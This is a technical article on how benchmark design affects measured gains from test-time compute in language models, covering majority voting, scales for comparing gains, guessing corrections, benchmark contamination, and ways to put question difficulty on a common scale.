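Suppose a model answers a question correctly 30% of the time, gives one particular wrong answer 40% of the time, and spreads its remaining attempts across other answers. The chance that at least one of ten attempts is correct is 97%. But if the most common answer is selected, that wrong answer becomes more likely to win as the number of attempts grows, and accuracy on this question falls from 30% towards zero.

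Now suppose the model is also correct 30% of the time on a second question, but no wrong answer appears more than 10% of the time. With enough attempts, the correct answer almost always wins the vote. Both questions have the same single-attempt success rate, p, and so the same pass@k curve, but voting has opposite effects on them. How much voting helps therefore depends on how wrong answers cluster as well as on the distribution of p.

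As the number of attempts grows, voting accuracy on a benchmark approaches the share of questions on which the model's most common answer is correct. Bay and Yearick call this the modal ceiling. They measured it using 256 attempts by a small model, Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, at each of 500 competition mathematics problems. A single attempt was correct about 27% of the time. At least one of the 256 attempts was correct on 88% of problems, but the vote was correct on only 45%. Voting accuracy had almost stopped rising by 64 attempts.

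Most of the successful votes came from problems that the model usually got wrong. Voting chose the correct answer on 45% of the problems, but the model was correct more than half the time on only 20%. On the other 25%, the correct answer won because the errors were scattered across different wrong answers.

The gap between the gain with a perfect verifier and the gain with voting is smaller for stronger models on easier problems. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, Llama-3-8B-Instruct was correct on 77% of single attempts. With 10,000 attempts, it produced at least one correct answer on nearly every problem, while accuracy with voting levelled off at 87%. The gain was therefore about 23 points with a perfect verifier and 10 with voting. For Llama-3-70B-Instruct, which started at 93%, the gains were 7 and 4 points.

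When voting stops improving accuracy, the same model can still score higher with a similar amount of compute if its answers are combined another way. In *Multi-Agent Reasoning Improves Compute Efficiency*, voting levelled off at about ten samples and reached 68.7% on MMLU-Pro, up from 64.3% for a single chain of thought. At a comparable compute budget, mixture-of-agents, in which copies of the model propose answers and further copies read and combine them, reached 71.4%.

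The selection ceiling can also be a real feature of a domain. Bay and Yearick point out that test suites can check programs and proof checkers can check formal proofs, while most domains have no reliable verifier. If legal advice gains little from a hundred attempts because nobody can identify the best one, users face that limit too. A benchmark that uses its answer key to select the best attempt exaggerates the gain, because users have no answer key. The relevant curve for a cap is the one for the selection method people would actually use.

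Bay and Yearick also describe a correlation ceiling, which limits how precisely repeated attempts measure a benchmark average and does not limit accuracy. Attempts at the same question tend to succeed or fail together because some questions are easier than others. If ρ is the correlation between two such attempts, then n attempts carry as much information about the average as

n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

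independent observations. This can never exceed 1/ρ. They found ρ between 0.41 and 0.61 on two mathematics benchmarks, so even 10,000 attempts at each question were worth only about two independent observations per question. Someone who wants a more precise average should add questions.

Nearly all of the correlation came from differences between questions. On the competition problems, each question's success rate barely changed between batches of attempts. This supports the assumption that plain repeated samples are independent for a given question.

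### The same gain on different scales

Even when a score has room to rise, the size of a gain depends on the scale used to measure it. A rise from 50% to 60% and a rise from 89% to 99% are both ten points, but the first removes a fifth of the errors and the second removes ten elevenths.

Another option is the log-odds scale, on which a success rate of p becomes ln(p/(1 − p)). Adding one unit multiplies the odds of success by about 2.7, which lifts a score of 50% to 73%, 90% to 96%, and 99% to 99.6%. If extra compute improved two domains by one unit each, the one starting at 50% would gain 23 percentage points and the one starting at 90% would gain 6.

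*Multi-Agent Reasoning Improves Compute Efficiency* reports figures that support different conclusions depending on the scale used. The researchers tested a compressed version of Llama 3.1 70B, a model without special training for long reasoning, on 1,000 questions from MMLU-Pro. The model answered each question 20 times. They called a question easy if the model solved it in more than 75% of runs, medium if in 25% to 75%, and hard if in fewer than 25%. They then used more compute through voting, self-criticism, debate between copies of the model, and mixture-of-agents, and averaged the results over all the configurations they tried.

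The table compares accuracy with a single chain of thought to accuracy with 15 to 20 times as much compute. The paper reports the accuracies and the gains in points. The last two columns are calculated from those accuracies.

| Questions | Baseline | 15 to 20 times the compute | Gain in points | Share of errors removed | Gain in log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 94.4% | 96.6% | 2.2 | 39% | 0.52 |
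| Medium | 53.0% | 61.5% | 8.5 | 18% | 0.35 |
| Hard | 8.4% | 17.4% | 9.0 | 10% | 0.83 |

The hard questions gain the most in percentage points and the easy ones the least. The order reverses when gains are measured by the share of errors removed. In log-odds, the hard questions again gain the most, but the easy ones gain more than the medium ones. If the three rows were three domains, the choice of column could change how dependent on compute each one looked.

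The answers alone cannot show which column is right. As Choi explains, an ability scale fits the same answers equally well after any transformation that preserves the order of abilities, as long as the question difficulties change to match. The choice between columns therefore has to depend on what someone wants to know.

Percentage points are useful for estimating how many correct answers a model would lose under a cap on test-time compute. If it were limited to a single chain of thought, the model would lose about 90 correct answers on 1,000 hard questions and 22 on 1,000 easy ones. Unlike changes in log-odds, these losses can also be added together to get the total for a workload of mixed difficulty.

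The share of errors removed matters more when mistakes have serious consequences, or when a single mistake makes a long task fail. Suppose a task requires getting 20 steps right, each as easy as the easy questions above. If errors are independent, the model completes the task 32% of the time at the baseline and 50% of the time with the larger budget, so a gain of 2.2 points per step becomes a gain of 18 points for the task. Someone who saw only the single-step benchmark might conclude that capping the budget would do little harm.

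Log-odds are useful for comparing the gains from compute at different starting accuracies, but they magnify noise near 0% and 100%. On a 41-problem test, going from 20 correct to 21 adds 0.10 to the log-odds, while going from 39 to 40 adds 0.72. A score of exactly 0% or 100% has no finite log-odds.

Log-odds also don't make gains comparable for every method. With ten independent attempts and a perfect verifier, a question with a 50% success rate on one attempt gains 6.9 log-odds units, while one with a 1% success rate gains 2.3. Both gain the same amount on the scale ln(−ln(1 − p)), because making k attempts multiplies −ln(1 − p) by k. That scale suits repeated sampling, but there is no reason to expect it to suit longer reasoning.

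The MMLU-Pro figures also need some caution on any scale. If 500 of the 1,000 questions were easy, the 2.2-point gain would be only 11 more correct answers, with errors falling from 28 to 17. Some of the improvement on hard questions may be regression to the mean, since questions end up in the hard group partly through bad luck in the 20 runs. The log-odds of a group's average accuracy is not the average of the log-odds of its questions, so the last column gives only a rough comparison.

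Accuracy rose unevenly as compute increased. With up to five times the baseline compute, it had already risen by 5.6 points on medium questions and 5.2 on hard ones, more than half of the eventual gains. On hard questions, it then stayed between 14% and 15% until the highest range of compute, where it reached 17.4%. Each range contains a different mix of methods, and the most successful mixture-of-agents configuration was among those that used the most compute. The late rise may therefore reflect a better method as much as additional compute.

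### Guessing and the lower end of the scale

At the low end of the scale, repeated guessing can raise a model's score even when it has no relevant knowledge. A random guesser gets 25% on questions with four options. If it makes five independent guesses at each question and a perfect verifier picks out any correct one, its score rises to 1 − 0.75⁵, or 76%. The same procedure raises the score from 10% to 41% with ten options, and from 0.1% to 0.5% with the thousand possible answers of an AIME problem.

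Suppose that a model can answer half the questions in both science and mathematics and guesses the rest at random. The science test has four options per question, while the mathematics test uses AIME's format, in which each answer is an integer from 0 to 999. With five attempts and a perfect verifier, the science score rises from 62.5% to about 88%, while the mathematics score rises by only about 0.2 points from just over 50%. Science appears to benefit far more from compute, but the model is equally capable in both subjects, and the extra attempts only give it more chances to guess correctly.

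A verifier that could always recognise the correct option could simply answer a multiple-choice question itself. Voting removes this exaggeration, because a random guesser's most frequent choice is still correct only a quarter of the time. The usual correction for guessing also helps when the model gives one answer per question. If g is the score from blind guessing, the corrected score is

(observed score − g) / (1 − g).

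This correction matters because guessing can also hide a gain. Suppose longer reasoning raises the share of questions a model solves without guessing from 20% to 40%. Its score on an open-ended test rises by 20 points, but on a test with four options, guessing raises both scores, and the gain is only 15 points, from 40% to 55%. Dividing that gain by 1 − g, where g is the 25% chance of guessing correctly, recovers the full 20 points. With five attempts and a perfect verifier, g would have to be 76%, the chance that at least one of five independent guesses is correct.

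The correction assumes that a model guesses evenly among the options when it can't solve a question, which is often untrue. Most MMLU-Pro questions have ten options, so blind guessing would earn about 10%. Llama's baseline score on the hard questions is slightly lower, at 8.4%, so the formula would make it negative. On at least some of those questions, the model probably picks one wrong option most often, and taking more votes would only make it choose that option more reliably.

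## How does contamination change the measured returns?

Contamination can make the returns to test-time compute look smaller or larger than they are. Unlike a faulty answer key, which affects every model that takes the test, it affects only the models that trained on the questions.

Suppose that a model has memorised a share c of a benchmark's questions so well that it solves them at any budget. Those questions have nothing left to gain, so

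measured gain = (1 − c) × gain on the other questions.

If 30% of a benchmark's questions are contaminated and gain nothing from extra compute, and the other questions gain 40 points, the benchmark gains 28 points. An uncontaminated benchmark in another domain could gain the full 40, even if compute helps equally on uncontaminated questions in both domains.

Exposure can also have a weaker effect. Suppose that training on a worked solution raises the chance of success per attempt from 0.001 to 0.1. Going from 1 attempt to 100 with a perfect verifier would then add about 90 points on that question, compared with about 9 without exposure. If 30% of a benchmark's questions are like this, the measured gain is about 24 points too high. The error reverses at larger budgets. Going from 100 attempts to 10,000 would add about 90 points without exposure but almost nothing with it, because the exposed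 model almost always solves the question within 100 attempts.

Both cases follow from one formula:

bias = c × (gain with exposure − gain without exposure),

where the gains are averages over the exposed questions. Knowing c is therefore not enough to correct a returns curve, or even to tell whether it is too steep or too flat.

### How reliably models reproduce what they have seen

Models often get many questions wrong even after training on them. The contaminated model in *On The Fragility of Benchmark Contamination Detection in Reasoning Models* had trained on three full copies of each benchmark, but got only 40% of its single attempts right on each of AIME 2024 and AIME 2025.

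Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2026), in *Test Set Contamination of Generative Evaluations*, controlled the exposure more tightly by training small models (34 million to 344 million weights) on text containing between 0 and 3,162 copies of the MATH test questions and solutions. Ten copies or fewer made little difference, but at around 100 copies the scores jumped to near the maximum. When the researchers reworded the problems or changed the numbers, accuracy fell back to almost zero, because the models had memorised solutions without learning the mathematics.

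They also varied the temperature, which controls how randomly a model picks each token. At temperature 0, the model always picks the most likely token, so repeated attempts are identical and repeated sampling needs a higher setting. Raising the temperature from 0 to 1 roughly halved the scores of lightly contaminated models, but cut those of heavily contaminated models by a factor of up to 40. Accuracy fell most on long solutions. With 316 copies, the largest model lost about 45% of its accuracy on solutions of up to 100 tokens and nearly all of it on solutions of 400 tokens.

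A memorised question can therefore show large returns to repeated sampling. If a model reproduces a solution in one attempt out of 40, 100 attempts with a perfect verifier succeed 92% of the time, even if the model could not have solved the problem itself. These models are tiny by current standards, and Schaeffer and colleagues found that larger ones benefit more from the same number of copies, so the exact figures will not apply to larger models.

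### Why exposure differs between domains

Competition organisers and hobbyists publish past competition papers with solutions. Software benchmarks draw on public repositories that model developers also use as training data, and many knowledge questions appear on quiz sites. Newly written questions and puzzles that a program generates on demand are uncontaminated at first.

To measure this, *Infini-gram mini* (Xu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) searched large collections of web text for benchmark questions. It split each question into overlapping 50-character stretches and counted the question as contaminated if at least 80% of them appeared in the collection. The table gives the percentage of contaminated questions in DCLM-baseline, a filtered collection of text up to 2022, and in a single web crawl from January 2025.

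| Benchmark | Type of task | Text up to 2022 | January 2025 crawl |
|---|---|---|---|
| SQuAD | Reading comprehension | 40.1% | 2.7% |
| MMLU | Knowledge of many subjects | 27.7% | 13.5% |
| MATH-500 | Competition mathematics | 3.2% | 0.6% |
| GSM8K | School mathematics | 0.2% | 5.5% |
| AIME 2024 | Competition mathematics | 0% | 10.0% |
| SWE-bench | Software repair | 0% | 0.2% |
| LiveCodeBench | Competitive programming | 0% | 0% |
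| Humanity's Last Exam | Expert questions | 0% | 0% |

If a model had memorised every MMLU question that appears in the older collection, a true gain of 40 points would be measured as 29, while the same gain on GSM8K would be almost unchanged. The real distortion from exact copies is probably smaller, since a model often learns little from one copy of a question. The 10% figure for AIME 2024 represents only three questions.

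Exact matching finds little contamination in coding benchmarks, but searching for the same tasks in different words finds much more. Xu and colleagues found exact copies of at most 1.4% of MBPP, a set of short Python exercises. In *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization*, Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues (2026) searched the public training data of Olmo 3 and found equivalents for every MBPP problem and for 76% of the CodeForces programming problems they checked. None of the standard filtering methods they tried removed more than 6.5% of these equivalents.

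Their definition of contamination is broad because it includes training items that pose a more general version of the test problem. One MBPP exercise asks for a function that flattens a nested list. Knowing how to do this routine task would also help users, so it is not clear that all such items should count as contamination.

Researchers trained Olmo 3 on rewritten versions of half the questions in MuSR, a test of reasoning about long stories. Accuracy rose by about 20 points on both that half and the unseen half, but it did not rise on a related benchmark. That benchmark is a weak control, since Olmo 3 scored near chance on it. Removing the questions a model has seen may therefore not remove the effect of contamination from the returns curve, because exposure can also change the model's performance on the remaining questions.

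Contamination also shifts measurable gains toward harder questions. Spiesberger and colleagues found equivalent problems in training data more often for easier CodeForces problems, and *The Benchmark Ceiling* (2026) argues that contamination leaves most of a benchmark's useful information in its hardest questions. If a model already knows the answers to the easier questions, extra test-time compute can raise its score only on the harder ones.

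### Old and new examination papers

If models have seen old exam questions, they should do worse on new ones. *Inference-Time Scaling for Complex Tasks* (Balachandran, Chen et al., 2025) tested this by running nine models five times on each of 933 AIME questions from 1983 to 2024 and the 30 questions from 2025. All nine did worse on the 2025 questions. Llama 3.1 405B fell from 40% to 1%, and the five reasoning models dropped by between 7% and 30%, with o1 dropping the least.

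With 30 questions, the standard error of a score can be as high as 9 points, so chance could explain o1's drop but not Llama's. The new exam might also have been harder. But Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues (2025) report in *The Illusion of Thinking* that human contestants did better on AIME 2025 than on AIME 2024, while models did worse. This suggests contamination, although the contestants change every year and the comparison covers only one of the 42 earlier years.

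The drop is in accuracy, so it does not show how contamination affects returns. Balachandran and colleagues also plotted the best of five attempts for both sets of questions but did not compare the gains.

Zhang, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities*, asked whether AIME 2025 has itself become contaminated since its release. They used each model's MATH-500 score to predict its AIME 2025 score:

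logit(AIME 2025) = α + β × logit(MATH-500) + γ × D,

where logit is the log-odds, and D is 1 for models released after 6 February 2025 and 0 for earlier ones. If later models had trained on the AIME questions, they should do better on them than their MATH-500 scores predict, which would make γ positive. Across 90 models, the estimate was positive but not statistically significant (p = 0.15). The researchers found no clear sign of inflation but could not rule out a modest amount.

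γ would understate the contamination if later models had also trained more heavily on MATH-500, because both scores would rise. It could also be positive without any contamination if the developers of later models had become better at teaching them competition mathematics. The study is about training compute, so it doesn't show how contamination changes the returns to test-time compute.

### The audit of SWE-bench Verified

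SWE-bench Verified contains 500 real bug reports from 12 public Python repositories. The model has to fix each bug without seeing the tests that will judge its work. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports an audit of the 138 tasks that its o3 model did not solve consistently in 64 runs. At least six engineers reviewed each task. They found serious faults in 59.4% of them:

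- In 35.5%, the tests insisted on a particular way of writing the fix.
- In 18.8%, the tests checked for features that the bug report did not mention.
- The remaining 5.1% had other faults.

That is 82 faulty tasks, or 16% of the benchmark. Even if all the other tasks are sound, a model that had never seen the original fixes would struggle to score much above 84%. The best published score at the time was 80.9%.

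GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible. In one, the tests required a parameter called `edit_only` that the bug report did not explicitly specify. In its written reasoning, the model mentioned the parameter and roughly which version of the software had introduced it. OpenAI then used GPT-5 to question GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash about the tasks. Each model could reproduce the original fix or exact details of the problem for at least some tasks.

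In tasks like these, a model that has been exposed to the task can pass despite the faulty test. Extra attempts could give an exposed model more chances to recall the hidden requirement, but they would do little for a model that had never seen it. Longer reasoning might have the same effect, since the model recalled `edit_only` while reasoning. The 31 tasks account for 6.2 points on the benchmark, about the size of many reported gains from extra compute.

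However, OpenAI did not vary the budget or estimate what share of the tasks each model had seen, so the audit provides no value of c for the formula. It also covered only tasks that were difficult for o3, so its 59.4% fault rate may not apply to the rest.

### Studies that vary the amount of reasoning

To measure the effect of contamination directly, researchers would test one model on the original questions and on equally difficult rewritten versions, then compare the gains as test-time compute increases. The 2025–2026 literature seems to contain no such experiment, so the size of contamination's effect on returns remains unknown.

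Shojaee and colleagues compared the pass@k of models that reason at length with that of versions that do not, giving both the same total number of tokens. Both did about equally well on MATH-500, but the reasoning models were ahead on AIME 2024 and further ahead on AIME 2025. Contamination would explain this pattern if models could recall answers to the older questions but had to work out the newer ones. Rising difficulty would also explain it, and the researchers could not separate the two.

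*None of the Others* (2025) held the topic fixed and rewrote multiple-choice questions so that recalling the answer would not be enough. Reasoning models tended to lose less accuracy than other models. DeepSeek-R1-70B did worse than Claude 3.5 Sonnet on the original questions but much better on the rewritten ones. Reasoning may therefore help more when recall fails, so contaminated benchmarks may understate its value. But these models differ in training as well as in how much they reason.

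*Large Reasoning Models Are (Not Yet) Multilingual Latent Reasoners* (2026) found that models could sometimes answer questions from MGSM, a multilingual set of school mathematics problems, with all their written reasoning removed. Such questions have a flat returns curve, either because they are easy or because the model has memorised the answers. The researchers suggest telling these cases apart by slightly changing a question's meaning, since a model that relies on memory will tend to repeat the old answer.

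### Remedies

Date splits compare a model's results on questions from before and after its training. *Towards a Standard, Enterprise-Relevant Agentic AI Benchmark* (2025) recounts a well-known early case in which GPT-4 regularly solved "easy" Codeforces problems published before September 2021 but none published later. The result is more convincing because both sets of problems had the same difficulty label.

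Without such a check, a date split can replace contamination with difficulty as the confounder. If a model had seen neither set but had a 0.1 chance of success per attempt on the old questions and a 0.001 chance on the new ones, a hundred attempts would add 90 points on the old set and 9 on the new. The example at the start of this section has the same figures, but there exposure caused them. *LiveK12Bench* (2026) reduces the problem by sampling old and new school examinations in the same way, but the newer papers could still be harder. Evaluators could also test both sets on a model whose training ended before either appeared, since any gap would then reflect difficulty.

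Date splits may work less well for factual knowledge. *Reassessing High-Performing LLMs on Polish Medical Exams* (2026) found no consistent drop on newer exams, including some from after the models' training. Contamination may have been slight, or, because medical facts change slowly, the new questions may have tested facts that appeared many times in the training data.

Keeping test questions private keeps exact copies off the web, but similar problems can still end up in training data. Akhtar and colleagues found no sign that privacy alone prevents saturation. When Spiesberger and colleagues added rewritten MuSR questions to training data at a rate of 4 in 10,000, scores on unseen MuSR questions rose by 10 to 11 points. Scores on a private test that follows the same pattern as a public one could be inflated in the same way.

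Rewriting questions comes closest to holding difficulty fixed. *Contamination Inflates Scores but Rarely Reorders Large Language Model Leaderboards* compares each question with a paraphrase instead of comparing older with newer models, because newer models are both more likely to have seen the questions and more capable. But paraphrases can miss contamination, because a model that trained on reworded versions may do equally well on the original and the paraphrase even though both scores are inflated. Changing the numbers in a question is a stricter test, but it can make the arithmetic easier or harder.

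Generated tasks offer the most control. In the Tower of Hanoi, which Shojaee and colleagues used, moving n discs takes at least 2^n − 1 moves, so researchers can set the length of the solution by choosing n. But the tasks have to be new each time to avoid contamination. Spiesberger and colleagues found exact copies of at least 49.5% of the test set of ZebraLogic, a benchmark of generated logic puzzles, in Olmo 3's training data. The developers have since fixed this error.

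A program must also be able to produce the tasks and check the answers, which is feasible for puzzles and scheduling but much harder for legal or medical advice. If researchers compare fresh puzzles with published law questions, contamination still confounds the comparison because it affects only the law results.

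## How can difficulty be measured on one scale across domains?

Comparing equally hard questions from two domains requires a measure of difficulty that works in both. Researchers use six kinds.

| Measure | What it needs | Where it fails |
|---|---|---|
| Human labels | A judgement by the question's author or another expert | Coarse, and experts disagree about what "hard" means |
| Human success rates | Many people answering the same questions | Different exams have different examinees |
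| Human completion time | Timed work by people who know the field | Poor guide to questions that test knowledge |
| A model's own pass rate | Repeated attempts by that model at a low budget | Noisy, and specific to one model |
| Item response theory | Results from several models on the same questions | The scale has no zero or unit of its own |
| Rubrics | A written scale, and a person or model to apply it | Several numbers per question, and equal levels may not be equally hard |

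### Human labels and success rates

MATH gives each problem a difficulty level from 1 to 5. Similarly, examiners for the Korean college entrance exam award more points for harder questions. *KCSAT-ML*, a collection of that exam's mathematics questions, can be used to check such labels because it also records the share of examinees who answered wrongly for 339 questions, from yearly cohorts of hundreds of thousands.

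When models answered without extended reasoning, the human error rate explained 27% of the variation in their accuracy between questions, and the examiners' points explained 15%. With extended reasoning, these figures fell to 18% and 5%. The points were at a disadvantage because each of the 339 questions is worth either three or four. But even the error rate left most of the variation unexplained, so a question that is hard for students is often not especially hard for a model.

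Human error rates exist before anyone runs a model, so a model's weaknesses cannot influence them. However, they depend on who took the exam. For some years, Korean students took the mathematics exam in separate tracks, and *KCSAT-ML* combines those tracks. If the students in one track were stronger, a question that 60% of them failed was harder than one that 60% of the other track failed. The difference in difficulty is likely to be much greater between a question that 60% of medical graduates fail and one that 60% of school-leavers fail.

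### Pass rates and item response theory

A model's own pass rate avoids the problem of different examinees, since a 10% chance of success means the same thing in any subject. Pass rates on multiple-choice questions still need a correction for guessing. Researchers also have to measure the pass rate again for every new model, and they cannot use it to rank the questions that a model always or never solves.

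Averaging the pass rates of several models covers a wider range of difficulty, but the result depends on which models are tested. If half of a group of strong models pass question A, and half of a group of weak models pass question B, both questions have a 50% pass rate even though A is harder.

Item response theory (IRT) corrects for this by estimating the ability of each model and the difficulty of each question together. In its simplest version, the one-parameter model,

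P(correct) = σ(θ − b), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x)).

Here θ is the model's ability and b is the question's difficulty. If they are equal, the model has a 50% chance of success. If the ability is one unit higher than the difficulty, the chance is 73%. The chance is 27% if the ability is one unit lower and 5% if it is three units lower.

If the strong models above have an ability of 2 and the weak ones an ability of −1, question A has a difficulty of 2 and question B a difficulty of −1. A model with an ability of 0.5 would then solve A 18% of the time and B 82% of the time. Researchers don't know the abilities or difficulties in advance, so they collect the results of many models on many questions and look for the values that make those results most probable.

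Truong, Tu and colleagues (2026), in *Item Response Scaling Laws*, put this probability into the formula for repeated sampling:

pass@k = 1 − (1 − σ(θ − b))^k.

For a model with an ability of 1, ten attempts raise the success rate from 50% to 99.9% on a question of difficulty 1, and from 5% to 38% on one of difficulty 4. Truong and colleagues report preliminary support for this approach from 12 models and 120 questions. They expect an ability estimate to carry over from one benchmark to another only when both measure the same thing, which may not be true of mathematics and medicine benchmarks.

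### Human time

The formula uses only the difference between ability and difficulty, so adding 5 to every ability and every difficulty doesn't change its predictions. A difficulty of 2 therefore has no meaning by itself. *BRIDGE* (Liu, Gala and colleagues, 2026) gives the scale a meaning by linking it to the time a person needs for a task.

One study fitted a single difficulty scale to results from several benchmarks at once, including 170 software and AI research tasks for which the research organisation METR had estimates of human completion time. On those tasks, difficulty explained 81% of the variation in the logarithm of human time. Each additional unit of difficulty multiplied human time by about 2.26, so a task two units harder would take a person about five times as long.

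Liu and colleagues then used this relationship to predict human times on other benchmarks. On Cybench, a set of cybersecurity challenges, 92.3% of the predictions were between half and double the recorded time, although difficulty explained only 45% of the variation. They left out challenges that no model had solved, because model results give only a lower limit on their difficulty.

The evidence is weaker outside computing. The researchers also predicted times for GDPval, which covers work from 44 occupations, but did not compare those predictions with recorded times. They leave knowledge-heavy tasks to future work. A historian may recall a date in two seconds or not know it at all, and neither case gives a useful completion time.

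Two tasks with the same difficulty on this scale can also respond differently to extra compute. Liu and colleagues used the two-parameter version of IRT,

P(correct) = σ(a(θ − b)),

where the discrimination a determines how quickly success rises with ability. Consider two tasks that a model solves half the time, one with a = 2 and one with a = 0.5. If a larger budget has the same effect as one extra unit of ability, it adds 38 points on the first task and 12 on the second. They found higher discrimination on METR's tasks and on software repair than on GDPval. Matching tasks by b alone could therefore leave a difference in returns that comes from discrimination.

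### Rubrics

Rubrics describe what a question demands instead of who solves it. *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* (Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues, 2025) presents 18 rubrics, each with levels from 0 to 5 or more and three example questions per level. Eleven cover cognitive abilities such as logical reasoning, and five cover areas of knowledge. The other two cover how unusual a question is and how much work it involves. A puzzle about where someone will look for a marble that another person has moved might be at level 4 for understanding other minds and level 0 for quantitative reasoning.

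The researchers had a language model apply the rubrics to 16,108 questions from 63 tasks. The resulting difficulty levels do not depend on which models take the test, so they should not shift as models improve. They also predicted whether a model would answer a given question correctly, and did so better than methods based on the question's text alone, especially on new benchmarks. This is good evidence that the rubrics carry over between subjects.

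Rubrics can also separate different reasons for a low pass rate. If a model gets each of ten simple additions right 95% of the time, it gets all ten right only 60% of the time. A single harder problem could have the same pass rate. The rubrics would rate the set of additions high on amount of work and low on quantitative reasoning.

The drawback of this detail is that each question has 18 numbers instead of one. Two questions that both need level 3 logical reasoning may still differ in how much medical knowledge they require. Level 3 in logical reasoning also may not be as hard for a given model as level 3 in medical knowledge.

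### A benchmark as a mix of difficulties

With a difficulty for every question, a researcher can describe a benchmark's whole difficulty mix. Sun, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Your Benchmark Is an Empirical Measure Over Difficulty*, treat each question as a point z between 0 (easiest) and 1 (hardest). If s(z) is a model's expected score on questions of difficulty z, its benchmark score is the average

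S = (1/n) × [s(z₁) + s(z₂) + … + s(zₙ)].

Suppose Δ(z) is the difference between two models at difficulty z. A benchmark gives the average of Δ over its own questions, but a user may care about a different mix. Sun and colleagues measure how far apart the two mixes are with the Wasserstein distance W, the average distance questions would have to move along the difficulty axis to turn one mix into the other. For example, if every question in a benchmark has difficulty 0.5, its distance from a mix spread evenly from 0 to 1 is 0.25.

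Their first theorem limits the resulting error:

|difference on the benchmark − difference on the desired mix| ≤ L × W,

where L is the steepest slope of Δ. If two models differ by the same amount at every difficulty, L is zero and the mix doesn't matter. If the difference between them can change by 10 points over a tenth of the difficulty range, L is 1, and a mismatch of 0.10 can distort the comparison by up to 10 points.

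Δ can also be one model's gain from a larger budget, because the proof does not require two different models. Under the one-parameter IRT model with a perfect verifier, the gain from making ten independent attempts instead of one changes by at most 27 points per unit of difficulty. If a benchmark covers eight units, L is about 2.2 once difficulty is rescaled to run from 0 to 1, and a mismatch of 0.10 could distort the gain by up to 22 points, though the actual distortion may be much smaller.

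Another theorem concerns gaps, which are stretches of the difficulty axis with no questions. If extra compute helps only on questions between 0.60 and 0.70, and the benchmark has none there, its score will not change, however many times the researcher runs it. Sun and colleagues prove that if an improvement covers a stretch no wider than the benchmark's largest gap, no statistical test can guarantee a better chance of detecting it than the test's false-alarm rate. If the stretch is wider, enough repeated runs will almost certainly detect the improvement.

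This is a worst case, because real improvements are unlikely to stop exactly at the edges of a gap. Under the IRT model used to estimate the difficulties, greater ability raises the chance of a correct answer at every difficulty level, so some of the gain should appear on questions just outside the gap.

To compare real benchmarks, the researchers chose a uniform target mix. They prove that this is the safest choice when it is unknown where on the axis two models differ, because any other mix gives too little weight to some region where the difference might lie. However, stretching part of the scale would change which mix counts as uniform, and Choi explains that the answers alone cannot determine the scale.

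Sun and colleagues estimated difficulties for 25 benchmarks in seven domains. They ran 12 models with between 1.7 billion and 397 billion weights on 21 of the benchmarks. For the four agentic benchmarks, in which a model carries out tasks with tools, they used published results from other, mostly stronger models. The table groups their results by domain. "Mismatch" is the Wasserstein distance from a uniform mix.

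| Domain | Benchmarks | Average mismatch | Range of mismatch | Mismatch of 0.10 or more | Largest gap in each benchmark |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 8 | 0.096 | 0.064–0.164 | 2 | 0.031–0.217 |
| Coding | 2 | 0.156 | 0.148–0.163 | 2 | 0.049–0.165 |
| Agentic tasks | 4 | 0.063 | 0.036–0.084 | 0 | 0.051–0.149 |
| Science | 5 | 0.124 | 0.080–0.178 | 4 | 0.035–0.072 |
| Instruction following | 1 | 0.159 | 0.159 | 1 | 0.046 |
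| Logic | 4 | 0.087 | 0.077–0.099 | 0 | 0.027–0.128 |
| Medicine | 1 | 0.157 | 0.157 | 1 | 0.042 |

Ten of the 25 benchmarks had a mismatch of at least 0.10, and eight had a gap at least that wide. On AIME 2024, the five largest gaps together covered half of the difficulty axis. Small benchmarks like AIME 2024, which has only 30 questions, tend to have wide gaps, but HumanEval has 164 questions and still has a gap of 0.165.

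The choice of benchmark matters about as much as the choice of domain. Within mathematics, the mismatch ranges from 0.064 for OlympiadBench to 0.164 for MATH-500, about as wide as the range between domain averages. Medicine and instruction following have only one benchmark each, so their figures describe MedQA and IFEval more than the domains. Small errors could also change the count of ten, because a logic benchmark with a mismatch of 0.099 just missed the threshold and the typical uncertainty in these figures is about 0.011.

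A mismatch figure also doesn't show whether a benchmark has too many easy questions or too many hard ones. A benchmark made mostly of easy questions can have the same mismatch as one made mostly of hard questions, but a larger budget could affect their scores very differently.

To test whether the mix affects conclusions, the researchers removed questions from the eight mathematics benchmarks to bring each closer to a uniform mix. They then compared each benchmark's ranking of the 12 models with the ranking from the other seven benchmarks. The average rank correlation rose from 0.890 to 0.930, while removing questions at random left it almost unchanged at 0.895. Most of the improvement came from a few benchmarks, especially Minerva-Math, whose correlation rose from 0.601 to 0.790. This supports the claim that the mix can distort rankings, but the experiment did not vary the test-time budget.

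The data also give reason to doubt that one number can capture difficulty. On individual questions, a model that was stronger overall did worse than a weaker one in 4% of comparisons on AIME 2024 but 26% on MedQA. Medical questions may depend more on which facts a particular model knows. Part of the difference is probably noise, since the researchers ran each AIME question 32 times and each MedQA question only four times, and MedQA also allows guessing.

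Most attempts to fit IRT models with two or three kinds of ability gave unstable results, so the data could reliably support only one difficulty value per question. Difficulty may still have more than one dimension.

### Why 0.7 in medicine is not 0.7 in mathematics

Sun and colleagues fitted a separate IRT scale to each benchmark, then set its easiest question to 0 and its hardest to 1. A question with a difficulty of 0.7 is therefore 70% of the way from the easiest question in its benchmark to the hardest. Separate scales are enough for their measures of mismatch and gaps, which describe one benchmark at a time. But matching a 0.7 question from MedQA with a 0.7 question from MATH-500 would be a mistake, because the two scales are not linked.

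If true difficulties were known on one common scale, a mathematics benchmark might run from −2 to 6 and a medicine benchmark from −3 to 2. Rescaling each benchmark to run from 0 to 1 would then assign 0.7 to both a mathematics question of difficulty 3.6 and a medicine question of difficulty 0.5. A model with an ability of 2 in both subjects would solve 17% of such mathematics questions and 82% of such medicine questions. Adding a single mathematics question of difficulty 10 would also lower the same mathematics question from 0.7 to 0.47.

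Skipping the last step and using the original IRT values would not solve the problem. The fitting method assumes that abilities and difficulties both centre on zero. On a benchmark with hundreds of questions and only 12 models, this assumption puts the average question's difficulty close to zero, whether the benchmark contains school arithmetic or olympiad problems.

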